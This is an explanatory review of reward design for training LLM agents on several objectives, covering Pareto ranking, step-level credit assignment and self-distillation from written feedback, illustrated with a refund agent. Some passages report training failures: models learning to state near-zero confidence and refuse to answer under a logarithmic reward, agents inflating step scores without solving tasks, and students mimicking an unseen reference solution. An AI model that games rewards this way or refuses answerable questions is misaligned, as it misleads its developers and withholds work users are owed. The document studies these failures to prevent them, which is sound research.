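### Ranking attempts by Pareto dominance

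Li, Qian and colleagues apply another approach to agents that use tools. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, reward an agent for a correct answer and for using few tool calls. Their method, ParetoPO, ranks the attempts in a group instead of adding their scores. Rank 1 contains every attempt that no other attempt dominates, rank 2 contains those that only rank-1 attempts dominate, and so on. The advantage is then

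number of ranks − rank + 1 + β × (normalised weighted total − 0.5)

The weighted total only separates attempts of the same rank, because β is at most 1. The experiments used 0.5.

Of the refund agent's four attempts, A (1,1,0) and B (0,1,1) share rank 1, while C (1,0,0) and D (0,1,0) share rank 2. With equal weights, A and B again receive the same advantage, although only B decided correctly. Dominance doesn't show which skill matters more, so the developer still has to supply weights to separate A and B.

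The method can also put less distance between right and wrong than a developer might expect. ParetoPO scores tool use as exp(−0.7 × extra calls), where extra calls are those beyond the smallest number in any successful attempt at the task. Suppose the refund agent makes three attempts and the weights are 0.6 for correctness and 0.4 for efficiency, as in the main experiments:

| Attempt | Scores | Rank | Weighted total | ParetoPO advantage |
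|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, three calls | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Correct, five calls | (1, 0.25) | 2 | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| Wrong, three calls | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The two correct attempts differ by 0.75, while the slower correct attempt beats the wrong one by only 0.50. A weighted sum would make both gaps about 0.30. For a developer worried that efficiency will displace correctness, a gate on efficiency is a more direct solution.

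ParetoPO nevertheless did well on the tests. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, a Qwen2.5-3B agent trained with ParetoPO answered 48.0% correctly with an average of 0.9 searches. The best competing method reached 44.4% with 1.0 searches, and Search-R1, which doesn't reward efficiency, reached 40.4% with 1.4. On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained with ParetoPO scored 80.0% with 0.9 calls to a Python program. Training on accuracy alone gave 77.8% with 2.1 calls.

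The ranking accounts for part of this. Replacing it with ordinary GRPO advantages lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on MATH-500 and 1.1 points on Natural Questions. These agents made about one tool call per task, so the results provide little evidence about long tasks in which a wrong early call affects everything after it.

An earlier stage of ParetoPO also multiplies all the rewards by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which grows when the policy extends the Pareto front on validation tasks. Li and colleagues call this dynamic weighting, but the factor doesn't change the ratio between the two weights. In their published algorithm, the factor is also the same for every attempt in a step, so GRPO would cancel it when dividing by the standard deviation. When they used fixed weights instead, accuracy fell by less than a point on both tests, which is consistent with the factor having little effect.

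Dominance becomes less informative as the number of attributes grows. If two attempts each pass every attribute with an independent probability of one half, the chance that one dominates the other is 62.5% with two attributes but only 11% with ten. Most attempts then share a rank, and which ones the algorithm favours again depends on the weights.

### Choosing a remedy

The methods differ in how much they add to the cost of training and in what the developer has to know beforehand:

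| Method | Extra cost | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Gate on the easy reward | Almost none | Which skill has priority, and what counts as success |
| COVER | Almost none | A covariance target for each attribute |
| STAGE | A 50-step trial run, then up to 100 steps per criterion | Limits for the stability test and the length of a stage |
| ORPG | A separate gradient for each objective, and memory to store it | Whether one objective has priority, and how strongly to rebalance |
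| ParetoPO | A validation check after every step of the first stage | Weights, and enough successful attempts to estimate how many calls a task needs |

If the developer knows which skill comes first, a gate is the best method to try. It adds almost no overhead, and a direct comparison with weights supports it. When no skill has clear priority, the evidence for the other methods is weaker. ORPG has the best evidence for two equally important objectives, but that evidence comes from only one pair of reward models. COVER's best target differed between models, and STAGE's advantage depended heavily on two benchmark columns. No experiment has compared all five methods on the same task.

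For the refund agent, correct decisions clearly matter more than short letters or few tool calls. The developer can reward brevity and efficiency only when the decision is correct, plot the three scores separately, and save the model regularly. If correct decisions still become less common after an early peak, a second run that rewards only correct decisions can help find the cause. A similar fall in that run suggests unstable training, which changing the reward weights is unlikely to fix. If decisions stay accurate, the other rewards are probably interfering, and the developer can lower their weights or return to the saved model and introduce them later.

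## Crediting the step that earned each score

Gates, weights and rankings change the advantage that an attempt receives, but the training algorithm still applies that advantage to every step. Even Fang and colleagues, who keep a separate advantage for each reward, apply each one to every token of the response. If the refund agent searches well and then makes a bad decision, training can make the good search less likely too. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of an attempt earned which result.

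### Three steps, one skill each

Suppose in each of attempts A to D, the agent searches for the facts, uses the shop's tools, then decides the case. Each mark now applies to one step. The table compares a single shared advantage with a separate advantage for each step. To keep the numbers simple, both methods subtract the group's mean but don't divide by the standard deviation.

| Attempt | Marks | Shared, all steps | Search only | Tools only | Decision only |
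|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1,1,0) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | (0,1,1) | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| C | (1,0,0) | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| D | (0,1,0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

C searched well, but the shared advantage discourages its search because the later steps failed, while A's wrong decision is again reinforced. In total, the shared advantage pushes four of the twelve steps in the wrong direction, while the separate advantages get all twelve right. The two updates are

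shared: Σᵢ Aᵢ × Σₖ ∇ log π(step k of attempt i)
separate: Σᵢ Σₖ Aᵢₖ × ∇ log π(step k of attempt i)

Each score now multiplies only the direction of its own step, so keeping the scores separate changes the update even without a non-linear operation such as per-attribute normalisation.

The shared version's mistakes tend to average out over thousands of groups, so part of the benefit of separate advantages is less noise. But separate advantages also change what the agent learns, because a search no longer gets credit for leading to a correct decision. If the checklist for a good search omits an important record, the agent will never learn from wrong decisions to open that record. A compromise is to credit each step with its own score and all later ones. The credit for a search then depends on all three scores, while the credit for a decision depends only on whether it was correct.

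### Rewards inside the text

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used this compromise for long answers to factual questions. They paid people to mark the errors in each answer, and used the marks to train three reward models. One looks for irrelevant or repetitive material in each part of a sentence, another for false or unverifiable claims in each sentence, and the third for missing information in the whole answer. The reward at token t is

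Σₖ wₖ × (model k's score for the segment that ends at t) − penalty for drifting from the original model

A token in the middle of a segment gets only the penalty. PPO then computes each token's advantage from current and later rewards.

One of their experiments comes close to isolating the effect of where the reward goes. They trained GPT-2 to continue prompts without toxic language, using the same toxicity detector in two ways. One version rewarded the finished text for low toxicity, and the other rewarded each new sentence by how much it reduced toxicity. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward apart from a constant, so both versions have the same goal. Averaged over three runs, toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the whole-text reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also lowered it faster. The texts had at most 48 tokens, far fewer than an agent's attempt.

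On long answers, annotators preferred the model trained on the three rewards in 30.5% of cases and the model trained on a single preference reward in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. This result is harder to interpret because the three rewards may simply have been more accurate than the single one. The reward model for missing information picked the right answer from a pair 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference model.

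### Separate advantages for blocks of text

GRPO has no critic to estimate how well an attempt will go from a given point. Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, adapt it to attempts that divide into blocks, each with its own score. In their main task, a model solves a mathematics problem and then states its confidence q, between 0 and 1, that the solution is correct. If c is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the rewards are

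solution block: c
confidence block: −(q − c)²

The confidence reward is highest on average when the model states its true chance of being right. Each block has its own advantage, which applies only to that block's tokens. The method averages over the tokens in each block, so a long solution doesn't outweigh a short statement of confidence.

The solution block can use the ordinary group mean as its baseline, because every attempt starts from the same problem. The confidence blocks start from different solutions, some right and some wrong, so comparing them all with one mean is misleading. Pavlenko and colleagues therefore compare each confidence block only with others that follow a solution with the same outcome. For example:

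| Solution | Stated confidence | Reward | Advantage within whole group | Advantage within same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 0 | +0.29 | +0.08 |
| Correct | 0.6 | −0.16 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | −0.64 | −0.35 | −0.14 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.07 | +0.14 |

With the whole-group mean as the baseline, the update encourages a confidence of 0.6 after a correct solution, although 1.0 was better, and discourages 0.6 after a wrong one, although 0.8 was worse. These advantages mostly reflect the quality of the solution. Comparing confidences only among solutions with the same outcome removes that influence. To check this, Pavlenko and colleagues took solutions to 100 problems and generated 32 confidence blocks from each, which gave a good estimate of the right baseline. The same-outcome baseline had the smallest errors for both correct and wrong solutions.

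They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with each baseline and compared the results with RLCR, an existing method that gives all the text a single reward of c − (q − c)². Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so lower is better:

| Training | Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR, one reward for all the text | 68.7 | 0.059 |
| Blocks, no baseline | 66.1 | 0.099 |
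| Blocks, mean of the whole batch | 66.2 | 0.078 |
| Blocks, mean of the group | 66.4 | 0.069 |
| Blocks, mean of the same outcome | 67.9 | 0.030 |

Separate blocks improved calibration only with the right baseline and did not improve accuracy. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the two methods performed almost equally well on this test, and RLCR was better calibrated on the harder AIME problems. So a carefully designed single reward can do about as well as separate advantages.

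A less careful one can fail badly. When the researchers replaced the squared error in RLCR's reward with a logarithmic score, the model often learned to state very low confidence and refuse to answer. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p and honestly states q = p. Its average reward is then

squared error: p − p(1 − p) = p²
logarithmic score: p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

A refusal with a confidence near 0 earns about 0 under either reward. With the squared error, an attempt never earns less than that. With the logarithmic score, an attempt earns less than a refusal whenever p is below about 0.65, and it earns −0.19 at p = 0.5. Separate advantages remove the incentive to refuse, because they reward the solution's tokens only for correctness. With separate advantages and the logarithmic score, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 76.7% accuracy, though it needed 1,024 steps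 and was at only 69.7% after 512.

The method needs clear boundaries between blocks and enough attempts with each outcome. If only one solution in a group is correct, its confidence block is compared only with itself and gets an advantage of zero. The experiments used groups of 32. With groups of eight, a refund agent that rarely decides correctly would often learn nothing about how to explain a correct decision.

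### Crediting the remarks in a conversation

A negotiation has no fixed blocks, and a friendly remark early on may matter only several turns later. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, train agents for role-played social tasks, such as persuading a friend to share the only blanket on a cold night. A judge, GPT-4o, scores each finished dialogue for how far the agent reached its goal. It then rereads the dialogue and rates how important each of the agent's utterances was to that result:

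credit for an utterance = score of the dialogue × importance of the utterance (0 to 1)

The judge does the same for the relationship between the speakers and for the knowledge the agent gained. The method rescales the three credits and averages them. A reward model learns to predict the average from the dialogue up to that point, and GRPO uses its predictions to compare 16 possible replies.

Multiplying a remark's importance by the dialogue's score still gives little credit to good steps in failed attempts. An essential remark (importance 1) in a dialogue that scored 2 earns 2, while a minor remark (importance ⅓) in a dialogue that scored 9 earns 3.

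The researchers varied both how they assigned credit and which dimensions they scored. The table gives the goal score, from 0 to 10, on the 14 hardest scenarios:

| Credit | Dimensions | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| None (model trained only to imitate GPT-4o dialogues) | None | 6.76 |
| Same for every utterance | Goal | 5.61 |
| All to one utterance | Goal | 6.64 |
| Shares that add up to the dialogue's score | Goal | 6.74 |
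| Each utterance rated separately | Goal | 7.21 |
| Each utterance rated separately | Relationship | 7.24 |
| Each utterance rated separately | Knowledge | 6.93 |
| Each utterance rated separately | Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |
| Each utterance rated separately | The same three and believability | 6.30 |

Giving every utterance the same credit made the agent worse than training it by imitation alone. Rating each utterance separately raised the goal score by 1.60 points, and adding the other two dimensions raised it by another 0.60. No run combined the three dimensions with equal credit for every utterance, so we can't tell whether the extra dimensions would help without separate ratings.

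The benefit of the extra dimensions is also less certain than it looks in the table. Adding believability lowered the score below that of training on the goal alone. Yu and colleagues suggest that believability has little to do with reaching the goal and interfered with the reward model. But training on believability alone gave a score of 6.93, so some of the drop may be variation between runs. When Yu and colleagues used the reward models only to pick the best of several replies, the model with three dimensions scored slightly lower than the one for the goal alone (6.85 against 6.97).

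Human raters scored 28 conversations per method, giving 5.80 to the agent trained on the goal alone and 5.89 to the agent trained on all three dimensions. This difference is much smaller than the 0.60-point difference in GPT-4o's scores. The average utterance had grown from 52 words to 77, which may have influenced GPT-4o more than the human raters. The score for secret-keeping, which neither reward included, fell from −0.06 to −0.61 across all 90 scenarios, on a scale from −10 to 0.

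### Rubrics for single actions

Agents that operate software take steps that a judge can check one at a time. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, trained Qwen3-14B to direct the diagnosis of faults in cloud services. At each step, the model decides whether to inspect the system, change something or submit an answer, and writes instructions for the components that carry this out. A judge and a simple format check score the decision on six dimensions:

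| Dimension | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.30 | Whether the reasoning follows from the evidence and advances the diagnosis |
| Target | 0.30 | Whether the agent is looking at the right services |
| Summary | 0.15 | Whether it reports the previous step accurately |
| Type of action | 0.10 | Whether inspecting, changing or submitting was the right choice |
| Format | 0.10 | Whether the output is valid |
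| Confidence | 0.05 | Whether its confidence suits the stage of the diagnosis |

The training situations came from 23 successful diagnoses. For each situation, the model proposed four decisions, and GRPO compared their weighted totals. Each step therefore gets its own advantage, but that one advantage covers all six dimensions, so a well-chosen target can still make up for weak reasoning.

On 63 other tasks, the success rate rose from 33.7% (an average of five runs) to 42.9% (a single run). These results support training on scored steps, but they can't show which of the six scores helped, because Yang and colleagues did not remove or reweight any of them.

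*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (Nanbeige LLM Lab, 2026) describes training a small open model with rubrics for single actions combined with a reward for the outcome. The rubrics cover, among other things, whether each tool call was accurate and how much useful information each turn added. During training, the rate of faulty actions fell by about 20%, and the score on the lab's own validation tasks rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0. The lab did not report a run without the rubrics, so the outcome reward may account for much of the gain. The lab also trained only on fairly easy tasks with short attempts, where credit assignment is easiest. It found that harder and longer tasks made training less stable and brought smaller gains.

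### Credit for the wrong step

A judge can credit the wrong step, particularly when it isn't shown what happened next. When Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each utterance without the rest of the dialogue, the trained agent's goal score fell from 7.81 to 6.69, slightly below imitation. Even with the full dialogue, the judge's ratings only partly matched people's. Across 20 dialogues, its correlation with four human annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.77, while the annotators' correlations with one another ranged from 0.72 to 0.93.

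When credit is misplaced, step scores rise without any improvement in outcomes, but other problems can cause this too. A more direct check is to stop an attempt after a highly rated step, let the agent finish it several times, and then do the same after a poorly rated alternative to that step. If the agent succeeds equally often in both cases, the judge is probably rewarding something that doesn't matter. This requires many extra runs, but checking a few dozen steps may be enough to reveal a serious problem.

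#### Good steps that don't finish the task

An agent can also earn high step scores without completing the task, as the refund agent would if it got a point for every record it opened. The AOI reward doesn't add up scores across steps, so extra steps don't earn more in themselves. But another inspection can look like the best choice at each step, even when the agent already has enough evidence. The score for submitting at the right time is part of a dimension with a weight of only 0.10.

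After training, the AOI model took an average of 10.9 steps per task, up from 1.9. It detected that something was wrong in 90.9% of the relevant tasks, up from 65.5%, but identified the faulty component in only 18.2%, down from 22.7%. In one task, the untrained model found errors in the advertising service and correctly identified it as the faulty component after two steps. The trained model found the same errors, continued for ten steps and incorrectly identified the product catalogue, which was only showing the effects of the fault.

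Yang and colleagues also suggest the opposite, that training taught the model to stop early, but their step counts contradict this. The training data may also have contributed, since 10 of the 23 training tasks were about detection. The warning sign is that the number of steps grows while the success rate stays flat or falls. Looking at each kind of task separately is important because the overall success rate rose here, which hid the decline in finding the faulty component.

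#### Skills that no single step shows

Some skills are visible only across many steps. Each of the refund agent's searches may be sensible on its own, but together they may miss a record or fail to show that two records disagree. A judge that scores one search at a time cannot reward good coverage.

Wu and colleagues avoided this by scoring missing information once, for the whole answer. When they removed that score, completeness fell from 0.266 to 0.123 on their reward model's scale, while relevance (0.516 to 0.565) and factual accuracy (0.825 to 0.799) barely changed. Someone watching only the scores for parts of the answer would have missed the decline. Similarly, if an agent gets good marks for nearly every step but poor marks for whole attempts, this suggests that the rubric needs a score for the whole attempt.

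For the refund agent, the scores for searching and using tools can go mainly to those steps. The score for a correct decision should go to the decision and, with a smaller weight, to the steps before it, because they supplied the evidence. A coverage score has to apply to all the searches together. The developer can compare the agent's letters explaining correct decisions only with one another, so that a clear letter doesn't lose credit because its case was hard.

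## Giving the agent written feedback as well as a number

A score for a single step shows where an attempt went wrong, but not what the agent should have done instead. Suppose the refund agent tries to pay back 80 euros on an order that cost 60. A program scores the call 0, and training makes that call less likely. The call would also score 0 if the order number were wrong or the tool name were misspelled. The shop's software, however, returns the error message "Refund exceeds order total of 60," which identifies the faulty value and the limit that the agent broke.

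Written feedback can also help when every attempt fails. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score zero, but their error messages may each describe a different fault.

### Fixed fields or free text

Structured feedback has fixed fields. For example, the refund developer could ask a judge for one comment each on gathering information, using tools, deciding and explaining. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics in which every criterion has a title, a description and a label (essential, important, optional or pitfall). Free text, such as error messages, customers' complaints and a judge's general remarks, has no fixed fields.

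Fixed fields make the judge address every attribute, and a program can count how often each one fails. But they only cover the faults the form's designer expected. In free text, the judge can connect two failures, for example "The letter gives the wrong reason because the agent never opened the payment record." A developer can get the benefits of both by adding an open field for the cause to the form.

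Feedback also differs in when someone writes it. A rubric, written before the attempt, describes any good answer, while a critique, written afterwards, describes what that attempt got wrong.

### Using the message to correct single tokens

In distillation, a model called the student learns to match the next-token probabilities of another model, the teacher. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the same model in both roles. The only difference is that the teacher has read the feedback. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has four steps:

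1. The model attempts the task without feedback.
2. The environment returns a message about the attempt.
3. The model reads the task and the message, then goes through its original attempt and computes new probabilities for each next token. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the message towards its probabilities with the message.

The quantity to minimise is

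loss = Σₜ KL( π(· | task, text before t) ‖ π(· | task, feedback, text before t) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The algorithm treats the second set as a fixed target because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

This works like a policy gradient with a separate advantage for every possible token v at every position:

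advantage of v = log [ π(v | task, feedback, text so far) ÷ π(v | task, text so far) ]

Here are some possible probabilities for the refund call, treating each value as one token:

| Token | Without the message | With the message | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: issue refund | 0.95 | 0.96 | +0.01 |
| Order number: 5512 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Amount: 80 (what the agent wrote) | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1.95 |
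| Amount: 60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | +1.10 |

GRPO would give every token in the call the same advantage, whereas SDPO puts nearly all of the penalty on the wrong amount. SDPO also makes "60" more likely, even though the agent never wrote it.

If another attempt in the group succeeded, the teacher also receives that attempt as a sample solution. Hübotter and colleagues keep the teacher from changing too quickly, for instance by using a moving average of the model's recent parameters. The best accuracy in a programming test was 49.3% with the moving average and 36.1% with no such restraint, and the unrestrained training eventually diverged. The extra computation is small because re-scoring an existing attempt is much faster than generating a new one.

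#### Results against GRPO

Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of recent problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated attempts. It still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged its advantages over each attempt, giving every token in the attempt the same value. Some of the gain therefore comes from the extra information, not only from assigning credit more finely.

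That information was not all in the error messages, as a comparison of different teachers shows:

| What the teacher saw | Student's accuracy after 60 steps (%) |
|---|---|
| Output of the programming environment, such as error messages | 39.9 |
| A successful attempt from the same group | 42.6 |
| Both | 48.3 |
| Both, and the student's original attempt as an example | 44.5 |

The student did not reach GRPO's final 41.2% with messages alone, though it had trained for fewer steps. The messages were most useful alongside a solution. Showing the teacher the original attempt as well made it stick to that attempt and explore less.

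The results on tool use are weaker. The model had to turn a request into the correct tool call. There was no written feedback, so the teacher received only successful attempts. After five hours of training, SDPO scored higher than GRPO on Qwen3-8B (68.5% to 67.7%) but lower on Olmo3-7B (62.1% to 65.0%). Hübotter and colleagues leave long agent tasks to future work.

#### Learning during a single hard task

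SDPO can also train on one problem while trying to solve it. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. They compared it with best-of-k sampling, which makes k independent attempts and succeeds if any of them is correct. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as best-of-k sampling to reach a 22% chance of a solution. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for best-of-k sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept earlier feedback in the prompt.

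Reading feedback once was not enough for most of these problems. The initial teacher never solved them, but repeated small corrections still led to a correct answer. The test left out problems that no method solved, so the percentages don't apply to hard problems in general. This use also suits programming better than refunds, because an agent can't try a real customer's case hundreds of times.

### Learning from a second attempt or from the critique itself

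A user may explain what is wrong with a bad answer, but would prefer a good one the first time. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, therefore train the model with critiques and test it without them. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning over two turns mostly taught the model to revise well and often did little to improve its first answer. They propose two remedies.

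The first is also a form of self-distillation, but the model writes a new answer after reading the critique. Training then makes that answer more likely as a response to the original task:

weight = score of the revised answer − mean score of the first attempts
update = average of [ weight × ∇ log π(revised answer | task) ]

The choice of baseline can determine whether the model learns from good critiques. Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct, and all eight revised answers are. Comparing the revised answers with one another gives each a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. Comparing them with the first attempts gives each a weight of 0.75.

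Strictly, the update should also correct for the model having seen the critique before it wrote the revised answer. This correction multiplies together the probability ratios for every token, which makes it very noisy for long answers. Song and colleagues got better results by leaving it out, although this introduces some bias.

Their second method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique. It adds this loss to the usual reward objective:

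loss = −log π(critique | task, attempt)

To predict a critique such as "You never opened the payment record", the model has to represent what a good attempt would have included, even though no one shows it a better answer. It can also learn from the critique on every attempt. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the paper's theory implies that learning from the reward alone takes on the order of a thousand attempts to estimate a useful update direction. The theory covers a simplified model early in training, so it explains why the method could work but not how well it will work.

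The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with critiques from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. The scores below are for first answers, without feedback:

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO over two turns | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
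| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| MATH-500 | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| LitBench (story writing, 1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

(The MATH-500 row is for training on DAPO, a set of mathematics problems.)

Both methods more than doubled GRPO's accuracy on the first two puzzles but gained only two to four points on MATH-500. On Binary Matrix, training over two turns already achieved most of the improvement.

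A control experiment suggests that the content of the critiques matters. When the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse on both MATH-500 and Knights and Knaves. But the critiques came from a model about thirty times larger than the student. Some of the gain may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge, and a developer whose critic is no better than the agent should expect a smaller gain.

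*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines critiques of a group of attempts to guide further exploration, and reports about 2.2 times the sample efficiency of training on scores alone.

### The same rubric as text and as a score

In most of these experiments, the written feedback contained information that the score did not. A rubric allows a closer comparison of the two forms because a judge can use it to score attempts for GRPO, or a teacher can read it and guide the student token by token.

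Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, tried both on medical and scientific questions, and Gu and colleagues did so on science and general reasoning. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CriPO*, and Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, also combined the two. The columns show average scores, except in the first row, which is for a single test:

| Study and model | Untrained | Rubric as text | Rubric as score | Both |
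|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, medical test | 25.1 | 37.0 | 35.5 | not tested |
| Gu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, six tests | 65.9 | 70.6 | 69.6 | not tested |
| Xia and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, five tests | 64.2 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 72.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, five tests | 52.0 | 53.5 | 59.5 | 62.4 |

The first two studies found text about as good as scores or slightly better. Across four models, Rezaei and colleagues report average gains in medicine of 6.1 points with text and 5.9 with scores, and in science of 4.9 with text and 4.5 with scores. In the other two studies, text alone was clearly worse than scores, and Xia and colleagues found it worse than no training. Rubric-based self-distillation also did poorly in the ProRubric study, though it had a smaller generation budget than the methods it was compared with.

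The quality of the judge may explain part of this disagreement. Rezaei and colleagues scored attempts with GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak judge. When they used a stronger one, the score-trained Qwen2.5-7B rose from 36.3 to 39.2 on their science test, well above the text-trained model's 35.9. In medicine, the two models were then level. The length of training may matter too. Xia and colleagues tested every model after 400 steps, while Zheng and colleagues found that models trained on text alone peaked between steps 20 and 185 and then declined. But Zheng and colleagues tested models near their peaks, and the text-trained ones still did worse.

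In Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, though, text avoided about a million calls to the judge in medicine alone and led to fewer errors than GRPO. In an automated check of Qwen2.5-7B's medical answers, the share of false claims rose from 30.5% to 45.1% with GRPO but only to 35.1% with text.

#### Why the two work better together

Xia and colleagues looked for criteria that training on a total score fails to encourage. They call a criterion suppressed if the advantages of the attempts that meet it add up to a negative number, or to zero when no more than half the group meets it. Gathering information is suppressed in attempts A to D because those advantages add up to zero. In their medical training of Qwen3-4B, more than a quarter of the samples had at least one suppressed criterion.

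Their method, CriPO, adds two corrections to GRPO. If no attempt meets a criterion, a teacher given the missing criterion guides changes to the best attempt. If a criterion is suppressed, CriPO instructs another teacher to remove the passages that meet it. Tokens that this teacher would probably not write are likely to belong to those passages, so CriPO cancels their penalty or gives them a small positive advantage. The search is imprecise, since 44.3% of the tokens it found were formatting or punctuation and only 21.5% carried factual content.

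Zheng and colleagues use the teacher mainly on attempts with above-average scores, but also on weak attempts for which GRPO provides almost no training signal because their advantage is near zero. Their method, RELAY, removes the teacher once the student stops getting closer to it and continues with GRPO alone. In four runs started from the same checkpoint, removing the teacher led to higher later scores than keeping it.

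Unlike the rubrics in these results, a critique can point to a mistake in a particular attempt, and there is some evidence that this helps. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation in mathematics, describes an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic copied the correct steps of the student's solution and rewrote only the wrong ones. Training on these critiques scored 5.27 points higher than training with a teacher given the reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. The critique changed the teacher's probabilities mainly where the student had erred, whereas the reference solution changed them even for steps that were already right.

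### What written feedback needs in order to work

The model must be able to use the feedback. SDPO's advantage over GRPO shrank on smaller models, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A developer can check whether a model can use the feedback before training it, by putting the feedback in the prompt and measuring how much the answers improve. Rezaei and colleagues found that putting the rubric in the prompt improved answers by 31 to 46 points. Training kept only about 20% of that improvement in medicine and 11% in science, so the check does not predict how much training will help.

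A model may also answer better with extra information without understanding its own errors. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, gave Qwen3 models worked solutions to problems the models had failed in all twelve earlier attempts. Accuracy rose from at most 3% to between 41% and 64%. But when the same models checked partial solutions containing an error, they noticed it in only 13.0% to 25.5% of cases, even with the worked solution provided.

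The study's training results show that gains from self-distillation can be attributed to the wrong cause. The largest gains came when the teacher could use its long-form reasoning mode and the student could not. In that setup, students whose teachers saw only the problem beat those whose teachers also saw the solution, by 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 for the 8-billion one. The improvement came from the teacher's reasoning mode rather than the solution. The study used worked solutions, not critiques, but repeating the training with the feedback removed and everything else unchanged is a useful control for both.

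The feedback also has to be true. If the shop's software reports an out-of-date order total, SDPO moves the agent towards the wrong amount, because its loss doesn't check the result. Song and colleagues' self-distillation gives some protection, because a revised answer that scores 0 gets a negative weight or none. Feedback modelling gives less protection, because the model learns to predict false critiques as readily as true ones. Mixing SDPO's advantages with GRPO's makes training depend partly on the outcome again. In tests where the feedback came from running the code and was presumably reliable, this mixture helped the weak Qwen3-0.6B but slightly hurt stronger models.

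#### Feedback that gives away the answer

A teacher model that is given the answer can train the student to write as if the student had been given it too. In *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), students began to mention a "reference solution" that they could not see. These mentions became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 and then fell. *DOPD* (2026) found a similar pattern of early gains and later decline when only the teacher or only the student had extra information. Rezaei and colleagues reduced the problem by training on the final answer but not on the reasoning before it, where the teacher sometimes referred to the rubric. This raised their reasoning models' scores by 2 to 4 points.

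Robert and Qader take from robotics the useful rule that extra information is safe if the student could work it out from what it will see when deployed. The message about the order total is safe if the refund agent has opened the order record, but otherwise it trains the agent to guess an amount. "This customer should get no refund" is riskier, because the agent can learn to refuse without evidence. "You did not check for an earlier refund" is better, because it describes something the agent can do next time.

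Self-distillation can also narrow the range of solutions a model finds. Robert and Qader cite an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which the success rate of single attempts rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model's word choices were still more random than those of a GRPO-trained model. *DemoPSD* (2026) reports keeping this randomness 33% to 98% higher than SDPO does, but the earlier result suggests that more random word choices don't necessarily mean more varied solutions.

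### When the comments conflict

Suppose a judge writes two comments on one of the refund agent's letters: "Explain why the agent refused the refund" and "The letter is too long." Both comments are valid, but following one makes the other harder to follow. If the judge gave scores instead, the developer could control the trade-off with weights or a gate. When the teacher reads both comments as text, the trade-off depends on the teacher's probabilities, and nobody has chosen it. Adding "the explanation matters more" may help, but there is no formula for turning those words into relative weights.

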